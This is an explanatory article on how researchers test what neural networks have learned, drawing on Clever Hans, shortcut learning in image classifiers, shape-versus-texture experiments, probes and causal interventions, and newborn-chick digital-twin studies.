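# Controlled experiments for testing what neural networks have learned

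## How to test a learner that cannot explain itself

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Networks recognise faces, translate documents and generate chatbot replies. Their developers know how they trained a network and can measure how often it is right, but they can't tell from this what it learned. To find out, researchers run controlled experiments in which they change one thing (the training examples, the network's design or the inputs given after training), keep everything else the same and compare the results. Many of the designs come from psychologists who study animals, because animals can't explain what they know either.

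Chatbots produce sentences about their own reasoning, but these sentences need testing like any other behaviour. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, warn against mistaking words that training has attached to a process for a report on that process.

### What training does to a network

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and passes it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the products. In one common design it computes

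output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is an adjustable constant. A negative total becomes zero. The last layer yields a score for each possible answer, and the highest score wins. Researchers call the arrangement of units and connections the architecture, and the pattern of activity inside the network for a given input its representation of that input.

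The weights start as random numbers, so the first answers are guesses. For each training example the program compares the network's answer with the right one and expresses the error as a single number, the loss L. It then works out, for every weight, how L would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate of change and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over thousands or millions of examples. Language models learn by the same rule. Each example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the word (or piece of a word) that comes next.

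The loss L depends only on the network's answers, so two sets of weights that give the same answers on the training examples have the same loss, even if one captures the intended concept and the other captures a feature that happens to correlate with it. Testing on fresh examples from the same collection can expose a network that merely memorised the training examples, but not one that relies on a correlation peculiar to that collection.

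### Clever Hans

Psychologists faced this problem in Berlin in 1904. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was showing visitors a horse named Hans that answered questions by tapping its right forefoot. When someone asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, Hans tapped nine times and then ten. He also seemed to read, spell, tell the time and know the calendar. In September, a commission of thirteen men looked for tricks and found none. Hans also answered strangers when his master was away, which made fraud seem unlikely. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a longer investigation, with his co-worker Oskar Pfungst running the experiments. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes them one by one.

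Pfungst first varied what the questioner knew. He showed Hans cards with numbers on them, which the questioner could see in some trials and nobody but Hans could see in others. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When Pfungst repeated each problem with the sum known to the questioners, Hans got 29 of 31. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or sulking could not explain the failures.

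Hans evidently depended on something in the people around him. To find out which sense was involved, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Hans kept straining to see around them, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether he had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of those doubtful trials right. Anyone who counted them as "unseen" would have concluded that he needed no visual signal.

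Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After posing a problem, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Two observers with stopwatches checked whether the head moved before the hoof. It nearly always did for Pfungst and another regular questioner, but the timings were much messier for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest.

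Pfungst settled the matter by giving the signal on purpose. When he bent his head without asking a question, Hans tapped in 29 of 30 trials. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and straightened up at 14, Hans tapped 14. Finally, Pfungst took the horse's part himself, tapping with his hand while he watched the heads of 25 people who were thinking of numbers. All but two made the same involuntary movement, which was seldom as large as a millimetre, and none of them worked out what he was looking for. This explains how honest strangers could cue the horse without knowing it.

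### Horses and copyright tags

Something similar has happened with image classifiers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two programs that label photographs in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. Both programs had excellent scores on a standard collection of 9,963 images. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a photographer's source tag in a corner, which nobody had noticed, and one of the programs relied on the tag to identify horses. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the program's "horse" score fell markedly. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the program's label changed from "car" to "horse".

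The program at fault was a Fisher vector classifier, not a neural network. This older method works from statistics of small image patches. The other program was a neural network, and its scores hardly changed when the tag disappeared. However, its input had to be square, so the software padded the edges of each picture, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output.

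The tag and the jerk of the head are both shortcuts, cues that lead to right answers in training but are not the concept the researcher had in mind. A shortcut is possible only when there is a confound, a second difference between conditions that could explain the result instead of the difference under study. The tags were a confound because the horse pictures differed from the others in carrying tags as well as in showing horses.

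Lapuschkin and colleagues first found the tag through heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the classifier. Heat maps are weak evidence. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version a faint watermark lay on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in another on half of each, and in the third on none. They tested every network on all three versions. Each score below is the chance, in per cent, that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so guessing would score 50.

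| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row learned a shortcut, so they have the best score in the table when the watermark goes with dogs and the worst when it doesn't. The heat maps did not reveal this difference. Five popular methods, including the one from the horse study, highlighted the watermark strongly in all three groups of networks, even the group trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in a test picture accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while whether the watermark had gone with dogs in training accounted for at most 3%. The conclusion about the horse classifier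 still holds because the researchers also changed the suspected cue themselves by cutting and pasting the tag, as Pfungst did by bending his head on purpose.

### Three things a researcher can change

Suppose someone trains a network to tell mugs from bowls, using photographs in which every mug happens to sit on a blue cloth and every bowl on a white one. The network correctly labels 98% of new photographs from the same session. It may have learned the shapes of the objects, or only the color of the cloth.

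The easiest experiment is to change the test inputs. The researcher photographs mugs on white cloth and bowls on blue. A network that goes by shape will still get nearly all of them right, while one that goes by cloth will get nearly all of them wrong. A score near 50% is harder to interpret, because the network might be guessing or might go by shape for some objects and by cloth for others, so the researcher has to look at the individual answers. This experiment shows which cue one trained network responds to, but not why.

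To test whether the training data caused the first network's errors, the researcher trains a new network of the same design on photographs in which each kind of object appears equally often on each cloth. If the new network recognizes every object on every cloth, the first network's errors came from its training data, and the design can learn the shapes when the cloth no longer indicates which object is on it. A researcher can also remove some of the data, such as every photograph in which a mug's handle is visible, to see whether the network needs handles to learn what a mug is. Removing one part of the training data, the network or the input to see what changes is called an ablation.

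To test the architecture, the researcher trains two designs on the original photographs, which fit both "mugs have this shape" and "mugs lie on blue". Each unit in the early layers receives a small patch of the picture in the first design and the whole picture in the second. If one design then classifies by shape on the swapped test and the other by the cloth, the difference must come from the designs, because the photographs were identical. This inference fails if the second design also had ten times as many weights, since size would then be a confound. A learner's inductive bias is what it tends to conclude from data that fit several conclusions, and it can come from the training rule as well as from the architecture.

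### The standard controls

Researchers can test an untrained network, with the same architecture as the trained one but random weights, to measure how well the architecture performs without learning. If the untrained network already does well on a test, they can't credit training with the result.

An ablation needs a control that removes the same amount at random. Removing 300 photographs with visible handles also shrinks the training set, which alone might lower the network's score. So the researcher trains a second network after removing 300 random photographs. Only a drop larger than the second network's is evidence that the handles mattered. Similarly, to show that fifty chosen units matter, the researcher also switches off fifty random units from the same layer.

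Two networks with the same design and data can end up different, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. A single run may be a fluke, so researchers train with several seeds and report the spread. Clark and colleagues divided the photographs in five ways and trained five networks per condition for each division.

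Held-out items are examples that the researcher keeps out of training and uses only for testing. Without them, a network that stored every training photograph would look as good as one that learned a rule.

The remaining control is a comparison subject, which may be an animal, a person or another program that takes the same test. In *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, Voudouris, Cheke and Halina describe a strict version called yoking. In a study of cockatoos learning to open a locked puzzle box, researchers fed the states of the box and the bird's own actions into several learning programs, then checked which program's progress resembled the bird's. They had to simplify the task for the programs. Removing a metal disc, which takes a cockatoo delicate work with beak and claws, became a single yes-or-no variable.

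### What animal psychology supplies

Controlled rearing means raising an animal, or training a network, on experience the researcher fully controls, to find out which experience a skill depends on. The best-known cases involve newborn chicks. Field observation can't replace controlled rearing because explaining an action requires knowing "what the animal would have done if its circumstances had been different", a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* takes from the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson. A wild animal has only one history, which no researcher controlled. With networks, every training run on a chosen set of examples is controlled rearing.

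A transfer test presents new items after training, and a learner can pass it only if it learned more than the trained items. New photographs from the mug session would be held-out items but a poor transfer test, because the learner could still use the cloth to get the answer. Photographs of unfamiliar mug shapes on a green cloth would be a better test.

Psychologists also have a rule for interpreting the results, called Morgan's canon. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich quote it in *Building a science of animal minds* from an 1894 textbook by the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. Under the canon, an observer should not explain an action by a "higher psychical faculty" when one that "stands lower in the psychological scale" would explain it. In Hans's case, the observer should not credit the horse with arithmetic if watching for a nod would explain his answers.

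Many philosophers reject the canon as a general rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that "lower" has no clear meaning and that different kinds of simplicity favour different explanations. Morgan himself based the canon on evolution, not simplicity. He thought higher faculties had evolved from lower ones and would therefore be rarer in nature. That reasoning doesn't apply to networks, which have no such ancestry. Any reason to suspect that a network has learned a shortcut has to come from its training data. If an easier cue gives the right answers there, a low loss is no evidence that the network isn't using it. If the network still succeeds after the researcher removes the cue, the canon adds little.

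Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) point out in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that a learner can fail a test because the test is flawed, even if it has the ability being tested. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of a hidden object when someone moves it. Later work found that the container used to move the object had distracted them, and other measures now suggest that dogs can keep track of it. Similarly, language models used to look worse at adding large numbers than they were, because their software splits text into chunks that don't line up with the digits. Their scores rose greatly when researchers reduced that problem.

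A learner's errors can reveal more than its score. Once Pfungst had practised with Hans, the horse's few mistakes were seldom off by more than one tap. A faulty calculation could produce an error of any size, whereas a questioner who jerks his head a moment late causes exactly one extra tap.

### Looking inside

Everything so far treats the network as Pfungst treated the horse, from outside. Researchers can also record the activity of every unit. A linear probe is a simple classifier that they train on this activity while the network's own weights stay frozen. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the outputs of the units in one layer, a probe for cloth colour computes

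v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + c

and answers "blue" when the total is positive. The researcher fits only the v's and c. If the probe is right about held-out photographs, then the layer carries information about the cloth in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. An untrained network is an important control here, since a good deal of information about the input may survive random weights.

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information the probe finds. Some of Hans's visitors were sure that von Osten signalled to the horse with his slouch hat. Hans could see the hat, but he also answered the other regular questioner, who usually went bareheaded.

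Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information through causal intervention, which means changing the network's internal activity or parts directly and observing the effect on its output. In a 2025 example that Šekrst and Geld describe, Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A pattern of activity associated with Texas appeared before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this pattern and put one for California in its place, the answer became "Sacramento". If the model had not been using the pattern, the swap should not have changed the answer. Šekrst and Geld point out a weakness in the method, which is that the researchers identified the patterns in a more readable stand-in they had trained to imitate the model, although the changed answer came from the model itself. Some researchers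 hold that only work of this kind can establish a mechanism, while others think well-designed behavioural tests can do so too.

Von Osten had one horse. Pfungst's team rewarded correct answers with bread or carrots, so each test could also have taught Hans something, and in the end von Osten forbade further experiments with some series unfinished. A network is a file. Researchers can make as many identical copies as they like, give each a different test with the weights held fixed, and return to the original afterwards. They can also keep a complete record of its experience. Nobody could reconstruct what Hans had seen during four years of lessons, whereas whoever trains a network can store every example in the order in which it came. (Outsiders who study a company's model usually lack that record.)

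The third advantage is that researchers can examine a network's internal mechanism. Morgan lacked this kind of access in the study of animals. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, he imagined an intelligent chronometer that studies other clocks without being able to open them. It would assume that they all had a mainspring like its own, even those that run on falling weights. When Morgan then let it open the other clocks, it felt sure about those built much like itself, but it still declined to give an opinion on the kitchen clock, which had weights and a pendulum.

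## Images that set shape against texture

In 1961 the psychologist George Reynolds published *Attention in the pigeon*, an experiment with two birds. The pigeons earned grain for pecking at a lit disc when it showed a white triangle on a red background, but not when it showed a white circle on a green background. Both learned to peck only at the triangle on red. Reynolds then stopped the food and showed them the triangle, the circle, red and green separately. One pigeon pecked mostly at the triangle and the other mostly at red.

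The two birds' behaviour could not be told apart during training because the triangle and the red always appeared together. Two birds are too few to estimate how often pigeons rely on colour, but they show that animals can learn the same task equally well and still rely on different cues. Because Reynolds tested the cues separately, a bird could also have pecked at both. If he had shown a triangle on green, the cues would have conflicted, and a bird that had learned both might have looked like one that had learned only one. Much of the dispute about shape and texture in neural networks is about this difference between testing cues separately and testing them in conflict.

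### Cats with elephant skin

In ordinary photographs, cat-shaped things have cat fur, so a network can label a cat correctly from either its shape or its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested four convolutional networks to find out which cue networks use. In a convolutional network, each early unit receives only a small patch of the picture. All four networks had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

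The team first removed texture by turning objects into black silhouettes or line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these, which may have been because they needed texture, or because their training included no line drawings and they tend to do badly on any picture unlike their training photographs. To separate these explanations, the team made pictures that looked roughly like photographs but had the shape of one thing and the texture of another.

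They used a technique called style transfer. A program feeds a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin through a trained network, then adjusts the pixels of a new image until it resembles the cat in one respect and the skin in another. From the cat it copies which features appear where. From the skin it copies only a table of sums:

G(i, j) = sum over all positions p of Fᵢ(p) · Fⱼ(p)

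Here Fᵢ(p) is the activity of feature i at position p. The sum runs over the whole picture, so the table records which features occur together but not where.

The team combined 160 object pictures and 48 texture pictures from 16 categories into 1,280 images, and left out of the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons. Among their answers that matched the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The same figure was 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

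The instructions to human participants didn't mention shape or texture. In a control experiment, the researchers told ten other people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, and they still showed a substantial shape bias. In another control, the researchers cut silhouettes out of texture pictures instead of using style transfer. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, an early hint that the size of the effect depends on how the images are made.

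To test whether the architecture caused the preference for texture, the team repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the category, but the outlines mostly survived. When a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave an answer that matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 81% of the time, up from 22% after training on the original pictures. The test images were made with a different style-transfer method, so familiarity with one method's quirks could not explain the result.

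A second comparison confirms that the repainting removed local cues. BagNets are a version of ResNet-50 whose units each receive only a small square of the picture. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0% of the repainted ones, even after training on them. The full ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the repainted pictures. Texture was therefore a shortcut that ImageNet allowed, and the ResNet-50 design could learn other cues when texture no longer predicted the label.

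### What the score leaves out

The percentages above are shape-bias scores:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network labels 200 conflict images and gives the shape for 60, the texture for 30 and something else for 110. Its score is 60/90, or 67%, because the score leaves out the 110 other answers, but only 30% of all its answers follow shape. A program that picks one of 16 categories at random would name the shape and the texture one sixteenth of the time each, and would score about 50%. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) includes a network whose final layer was untrained and had random weights. That network's shape and texture percentages were scattered across the whole range.

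Answers that match neither cue are common. Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on the images. When any of the 1,000 labels was allowed, the networks named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%. When only a preselected set of labels was allowed, they named the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30%. The shape-bias score computed from these averages is 16% under the first rule and 40% under the second, although the networks and images are the same.

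The score can also rise while a network gets worse. If the network in the example drops to 40 shape answers and 10 texture answers, its score goes up from 67% to 80%. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they rounded the numbers inside several ResNets more and more coarsely, from 32 bits down to 2. The networks became less accurate, and the conflict images indicated a growing preference for shape, but a test that measured each cue separately showed that the networks had become less sensitive to both.

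That test resembles Reynolds's, since it shows each cue by itself. A network earns 1 point if the right label is its top guess, 1/2 if it is second, and 1/100 if it is hundredth. The average over all pictures is its sensitivity to that cue. Texture's share of ResNet-50's total sensitivity was 0.49 on this test, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the conflict images. However, the shape pictures come from ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the texture pictures from ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral. An even result therefore means that the network can use each cue where it is informative, but it doesn't show which cue the network follows when the two conflict, as in a picture of a cat with elephant skin.

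### Taking one cue away

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the conflict images for two reasons. First, the "texture" taken from a picture of chairs contains colours and pieces of chair outline as well as surface pattern, because the table of sums keeps any small feature, including contours. Second, the texture covers the background too, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. They also object that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

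So they stopped putting cues in conflict and suppressed one at a time. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid to break up the overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid to break up local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to grey. Twenty people and a dozen networks labelled 800 pictures, and this time the people chose from written names. The figures below give accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

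| | 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 6 × 6 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when most of the fine texture was removed, but only 28% when the small pieces were out of place. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape and has no inherent texture bias. The second ResNet-50 has the same architecture but was trained for longer, with more varied distortions of the pictures, and is much less fragile. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, comes closest to people.

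The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because the manipulations differ in strength. By the team's own measurements, at nearly the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while shuffling 6 × 6 pieces left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. To test their effect, the researchers drew the grid lines from a shuffled picture onto the intact one. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone cut the basic ResNet-50 to 54%, and full shuffling cut it to 7%, so the lines explain a good part of the drop but not all of it. The lines had little effect on ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, which kept 91% with the lines and 35% with shuffling. Some of the apparent difference in "reliance on local shape" between old and new networks may therefore come from how much false edges affect them. Modern training also often blanks out parts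 of pictures, which could help networks recognize shuffled ones.

Comparisons within a column are safer, since people and networks saw the same pictures. Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's by a fiftieth. The network therefore still depended on texture more than people did, whether or not "bias" is the right word for it.

### Why the two designs can disagree

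Suppose a hypothetical network adds up points for each category. Cat shape gives "cat" 2 points, cat texture gives it 3, and no wrong category gets more than 1 point from an ordinary cat photograph. On a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" wins 3 to 2, and if all categories work like this, the shape-bias score is 0%. If the texture is removed from an ordinary cat photograph, "cat" still wins with 2 points against at most 1. If the shape is removed instead, it wins with 3 against at most 1. Accuracy therefore doesn't drop in either suppression test. Both results can be correct for the same network because the conflict test measures which cue is stronger when the two disagree, while the suppression test measures whether the network can classify images without one of them.

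The dispute is also partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues used a photograph of many bottles side by side as their bottle texture. If a network responds to the outline of one bottle in that photograph, it is using texture by their definition but local shape by Burgert's. Both groups agree that a standard ResNet-50 depends heavily on small-scale structure.

Neither design is a good test of whether a network uses the arrangement of the parts. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) built pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to look like, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it labels both correctly. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 pairs. BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, so clues at the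 seams between pieces are not enough to score well.

Training on repainted pictures, which had greatly raised the shape-bias score, had little or no effect on this test. The retrained networks had evidently stopped relying on texture without getting better at recognising how parts fit together. A ResNet-50 scored 17%. Two vision transformers, which have a different design, had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (76% and 75%), but the one trained only on category labels scored 24% on this test, while SigLIP, trained on pictures with text, scored 78%. The best of the 86 networks approached human scores.

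Doshi and colleagues followed this up with a causal intervention. In a vision transformer, each patch of the picture can draw on information from every other patch. In DINOv2, a high-scoring network trained without labels, they restricted each patch at one layer to information from its near neighbours. Doing this in the middle layers made the score collapse. When they instead blocked the near neighbours and left the distant patches available, the score hardly changed. This is much better evidence that the network uses the overall arrangement than any shape-bias score could be.

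### Models that also take instructions

Training with language seems to push networks towards shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that vision networks shift markedly from texture to shape answers when language guides their training. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested a large set of vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. They presented the original conflict images as multiple-choice questions. The models' shape-bias scores ran from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50's and well below people's. Accuracy, the share of answers that matched either cue, averaged about 79%, so these scores leave out far fewer answers than the older ones did.

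Rewording the question lowered one model's score to as little as 49% and raised it to as much as 72%, with little change in accuracy. A model's default score therefore depends partly on what the question seems to ask for. Instructions had less effect on the human participants, as the results from those told to go by texture showed.

For current models, the best evidence comes from images with other kinds of conflict. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) combined objects in seven ways, such as laying the word for one object over a picture of another, or merging the coarse outlines of one picture with the fine detail of a second. It tested models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5 families and collected ten human answers per image. Most models recognised at least one of the objects in well over 90% of the images.

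The models varied too much to justify general statements about what "AI vision" relies on. People relied on the coarse picture in 79.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B. When a word covered an object, people named the object in 67.5% of cases and Gemma-4-12B did so in 93.4%. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the figure ranged from 29.4% to 96.5% depending on model size.

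Instructions shifted answers toward some cues much more than others. Asking Gemma-4-12B about the overlaid word raised the share of answers that matched the word from 6.6% to 98.7%, but asking about fine detail raised the share that matched the detail only from 55.9% to 66.7%. This may be because several of the cues that instructions barely affected were hard for linear probes to read from the visual information that reaches the language part of the model. The information was not lost altogether, though, and a model that fails to follow an instruction may still be able to do what was asked. When the researchers kept the model's weights frozen and trained a few extra inputs to its vision part, between 87% and 99% of answers matched the chosen cue in the coarse-against-fine and foreground-against-background tests.

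### Patterns with a rule and patterns without one

Just as texture correlates with object category in photographs, a rule produces statistical regularities in everything made from it, and a learner could pick up those regularities without learning the rule. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tried to separate learning the rule from learning the regularities with a simple game. The player sees a 7 × 7 board of covered tiles with one red tile showing, and uncovers tiles one by one to find all the red tiles while hitting as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles form a pattern that follows one of eight rules, such as symmetry, a pyramid, or a shape and its copy.

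For each rule the researchers then made boards with similar statistics and no rule behind them. They called these task metamers, after the term for lights that look the same colour though their spectra differ. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small network on boards that follow the rule, so that it predicts the colour of a hidden tile from the other 48.
2. Start with a random board, hide one tile, take the network's probability that it is red, and colour the tile by a draw with that probability.
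3. Do this for all 49 tiles, and repeat the whole pass 20 times.

The result resembles the original boards in how many tiles are red, how often neighbours match and how often runs of three match, with small exceptions for pyramids and symmetry.

This experiment, unlike the image experiments, also changes the training. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate network, or agent, on each of the 16 kinds of board for two million games, with rewards for red tiles and penalties for blue ones. They also recruited 800 people, 50 for each kind of board, and gave them a short explanation but no training. The researchers adjusted for each board's difficulty by comparing the scores with those of a simple strategy that clicks at random next to known red tiles.

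People did better on the boards with a rule than on the metamers, while the agents did better on the metamers. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It can't be explained by one kind of board being harder for everyone, so people and agents must differ in what they bring to the game or learn from it. Three other network designs, including a transformer, gave the same overall result as the first.

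The detailed results fit this pattern less clearly. The agents did better than people on the metamers of seven of the eight rules, but their overall lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.341). The agents also did better with the rule than without it for rectangles and crosses, and people did no better with it for symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues take the results to suggest that people tend towards abstract rules and these networks towards statistics. At least two other explanations would fit. The human advantage could come from familiarity with these particular shapes, since people had seen rectangles and pyramids all their lives and their instructions mentioned patterns, whereas each agent was trained only on its own boards. The agents' advantage could come from the researchers' use of a small neural network to make the metamers, which therefore contain only regularities that a small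 neural network can learn. If that network had learned symmetry perfectly, its boards should have been symmetrical. The metamers differ from the rule boards only in the respects that one network failed to learn, so it would not be surprising if other networks did better on them.

Comparing individual moves avoids some of these problems. The researchers compared the agent's next click on half-finished boards with those of ten people. On a symmetrical board, the agent tended to click a tile that symmetry guaranteed to be blue, while most people clicked one that had to be red. On a board with a shape and its copy, every person clicked near where the copy belonged and the agent clicked elsewhere. These boards are not a fair sample, because they came from rules on which the agents had done especially badly compared with the matching metamers. Still, an agent that had learned symmetry would not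 have clicked the blue tile, and this one had played two million games in which every board was symmetrical.

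## Networks raised in a newborn chick's world

When people and image classifiers respond differently to the same picture, the cause could be how they learn or what they have seen. People have years of experience that nobody recorded, while the classifiers were trained on a million labelled photographs. Researchers can use newborn chicks to separate the two explanations. Chicks can walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, so a researcher can raise one alone, control everything it sees from the start, and then train a network on nearly the same sights.

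### A week with one object

Justin Wood, a psychologist now at Indiana University, published the central experiment in 2013. He hatched 35 chicks in darkness and used night-vision goggles to move each one to its own white plastic box, which had a monitor at each end. For a week, each chick saw a single animated object, about 8 cm long, which rocked through 60 degrees and never showed its other sides. Nothing else in the box behaved like an object, including the food, which was grain because a heap of grain has no fixed shape.

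Chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to something they see in their first days and try to stay close to it. To test them, Wood used two monitors in the second week, for 20 minutes of every hour. One showed the object the chick had imprinted on, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of similar size and colour. The imprinted object appeared in one of 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new, and each range came up 14 times. Wood counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near the imprinted object than near the other. Correct choices earned no food, so the trials could not teach the chicks the answer, whereas Pfungst's carrots might have taught Hans.

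The design also guards against chicks succeeding by comparing images pixel by pixel. As Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, the unfamiliar object always appeared from the angle at which the chick had seen its own object all week. On most trials, its image was therefore closer to what the chick had seen than the image of the chick's own object from a new angle. A chick that only compared pixels would have gone to the wrong monitor on those trials. In their analysis, 87% of the chicks recognised their own object across the new views. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, found that chicks can recognise an object from new views after seeing just three images of it, 15 degrees apart. They also found that signals like those in the retina or the first visual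 area of the brain can't explain this ability.

Wood concluded in 2013 that chicks hatch with mechanisms for recognising objects from any angle, because a week of seeing one side of one object seemed far too little experience to learn the skill from.

### Building a digital twin

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested that assumption by training networks on what a chick in the box could have seen. They call the method a digital twin, and it works like this:

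1. Rebuild the box in a video-game engine, with the same proportions and the same animations on its monitors.
2. Send a virtual agent with a camera on its head around the box. The agent walks to a random spot while looking at the object, turns its head 30 degrees each way about three axes, and then picks another spot. Save what the camera sees as images of 64 × 64 pixels, up to 80,000 for each of Wood's four rearing conditions (two objects, each seen from the front or the side).
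3. Train a network on these images without any labels, starting from random weights, and then freeze the weights.
4. Record the test displays with the same kind of agent.
5. Fit a linear probe to the network's last layer. The probe learns to tell the two objects apart from labelled images in 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, and then has to label the images in the twelfth. Repeat this until every range has been the one left out.

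Training without labels requires some other way to compute a loss. Two of the five methods, the autoencoder and the variational autoencoder, compress each image into a short list of numbers and try to rebuild it. A third, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of every image, for example by blurring it or shifting its colours, and uses the loss

L = −log( e^(s(a, a′)/τ) / Σₖ e^(s(a, k)/τ) )

Here a and a′ are the network's representations of the two copies, s measures how similar two representations are, and τ is a constant. The sum runs over a′ and the representations of the copies of all the other images in the batch. The loss falls when the representations of the two copies become more alike and those of the other images become less like them. The last two methods, BYOL and Barlow Twins, also make the representations of altered copies agree, but without training them to differ from those of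 other images.

All five methods scored above the 50% expected from guessing. With 18-layer convolutional networks and 10,000 images, scores ranged from 68.5% for the variational autoencoder to 82.6% for SimCLR. A sixth method reached the chicks' level while training each part of the network on its own loss. This matters for the comparison with animals because brains probably can't send errors back through all their layers the way ordinary training does.

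### What untrained networks could already do

Pandey and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. A 10-layer network scored 60.1% and a 34-layer network scored 76.1%. Untrained networks can score this well because a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, so an object produces similar activity wherever it appears, even if the filters are untrained. The labelled probe can then use whichever of the 512 outputs happen to differ between the two objects.

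The variational autoencoder's 68.5% is hardly evidence of learning on its own, because an untrained 34-layer network scored higher. SimCLR training raised the 34-layer network's score by only 4.2 points, so about 26 of the 30 points by which it beat guessing were there before training. The same training raised the 10-layer network's score from 60.1% to 88.9%, the highest of all, so most of that network's success does come from the images.

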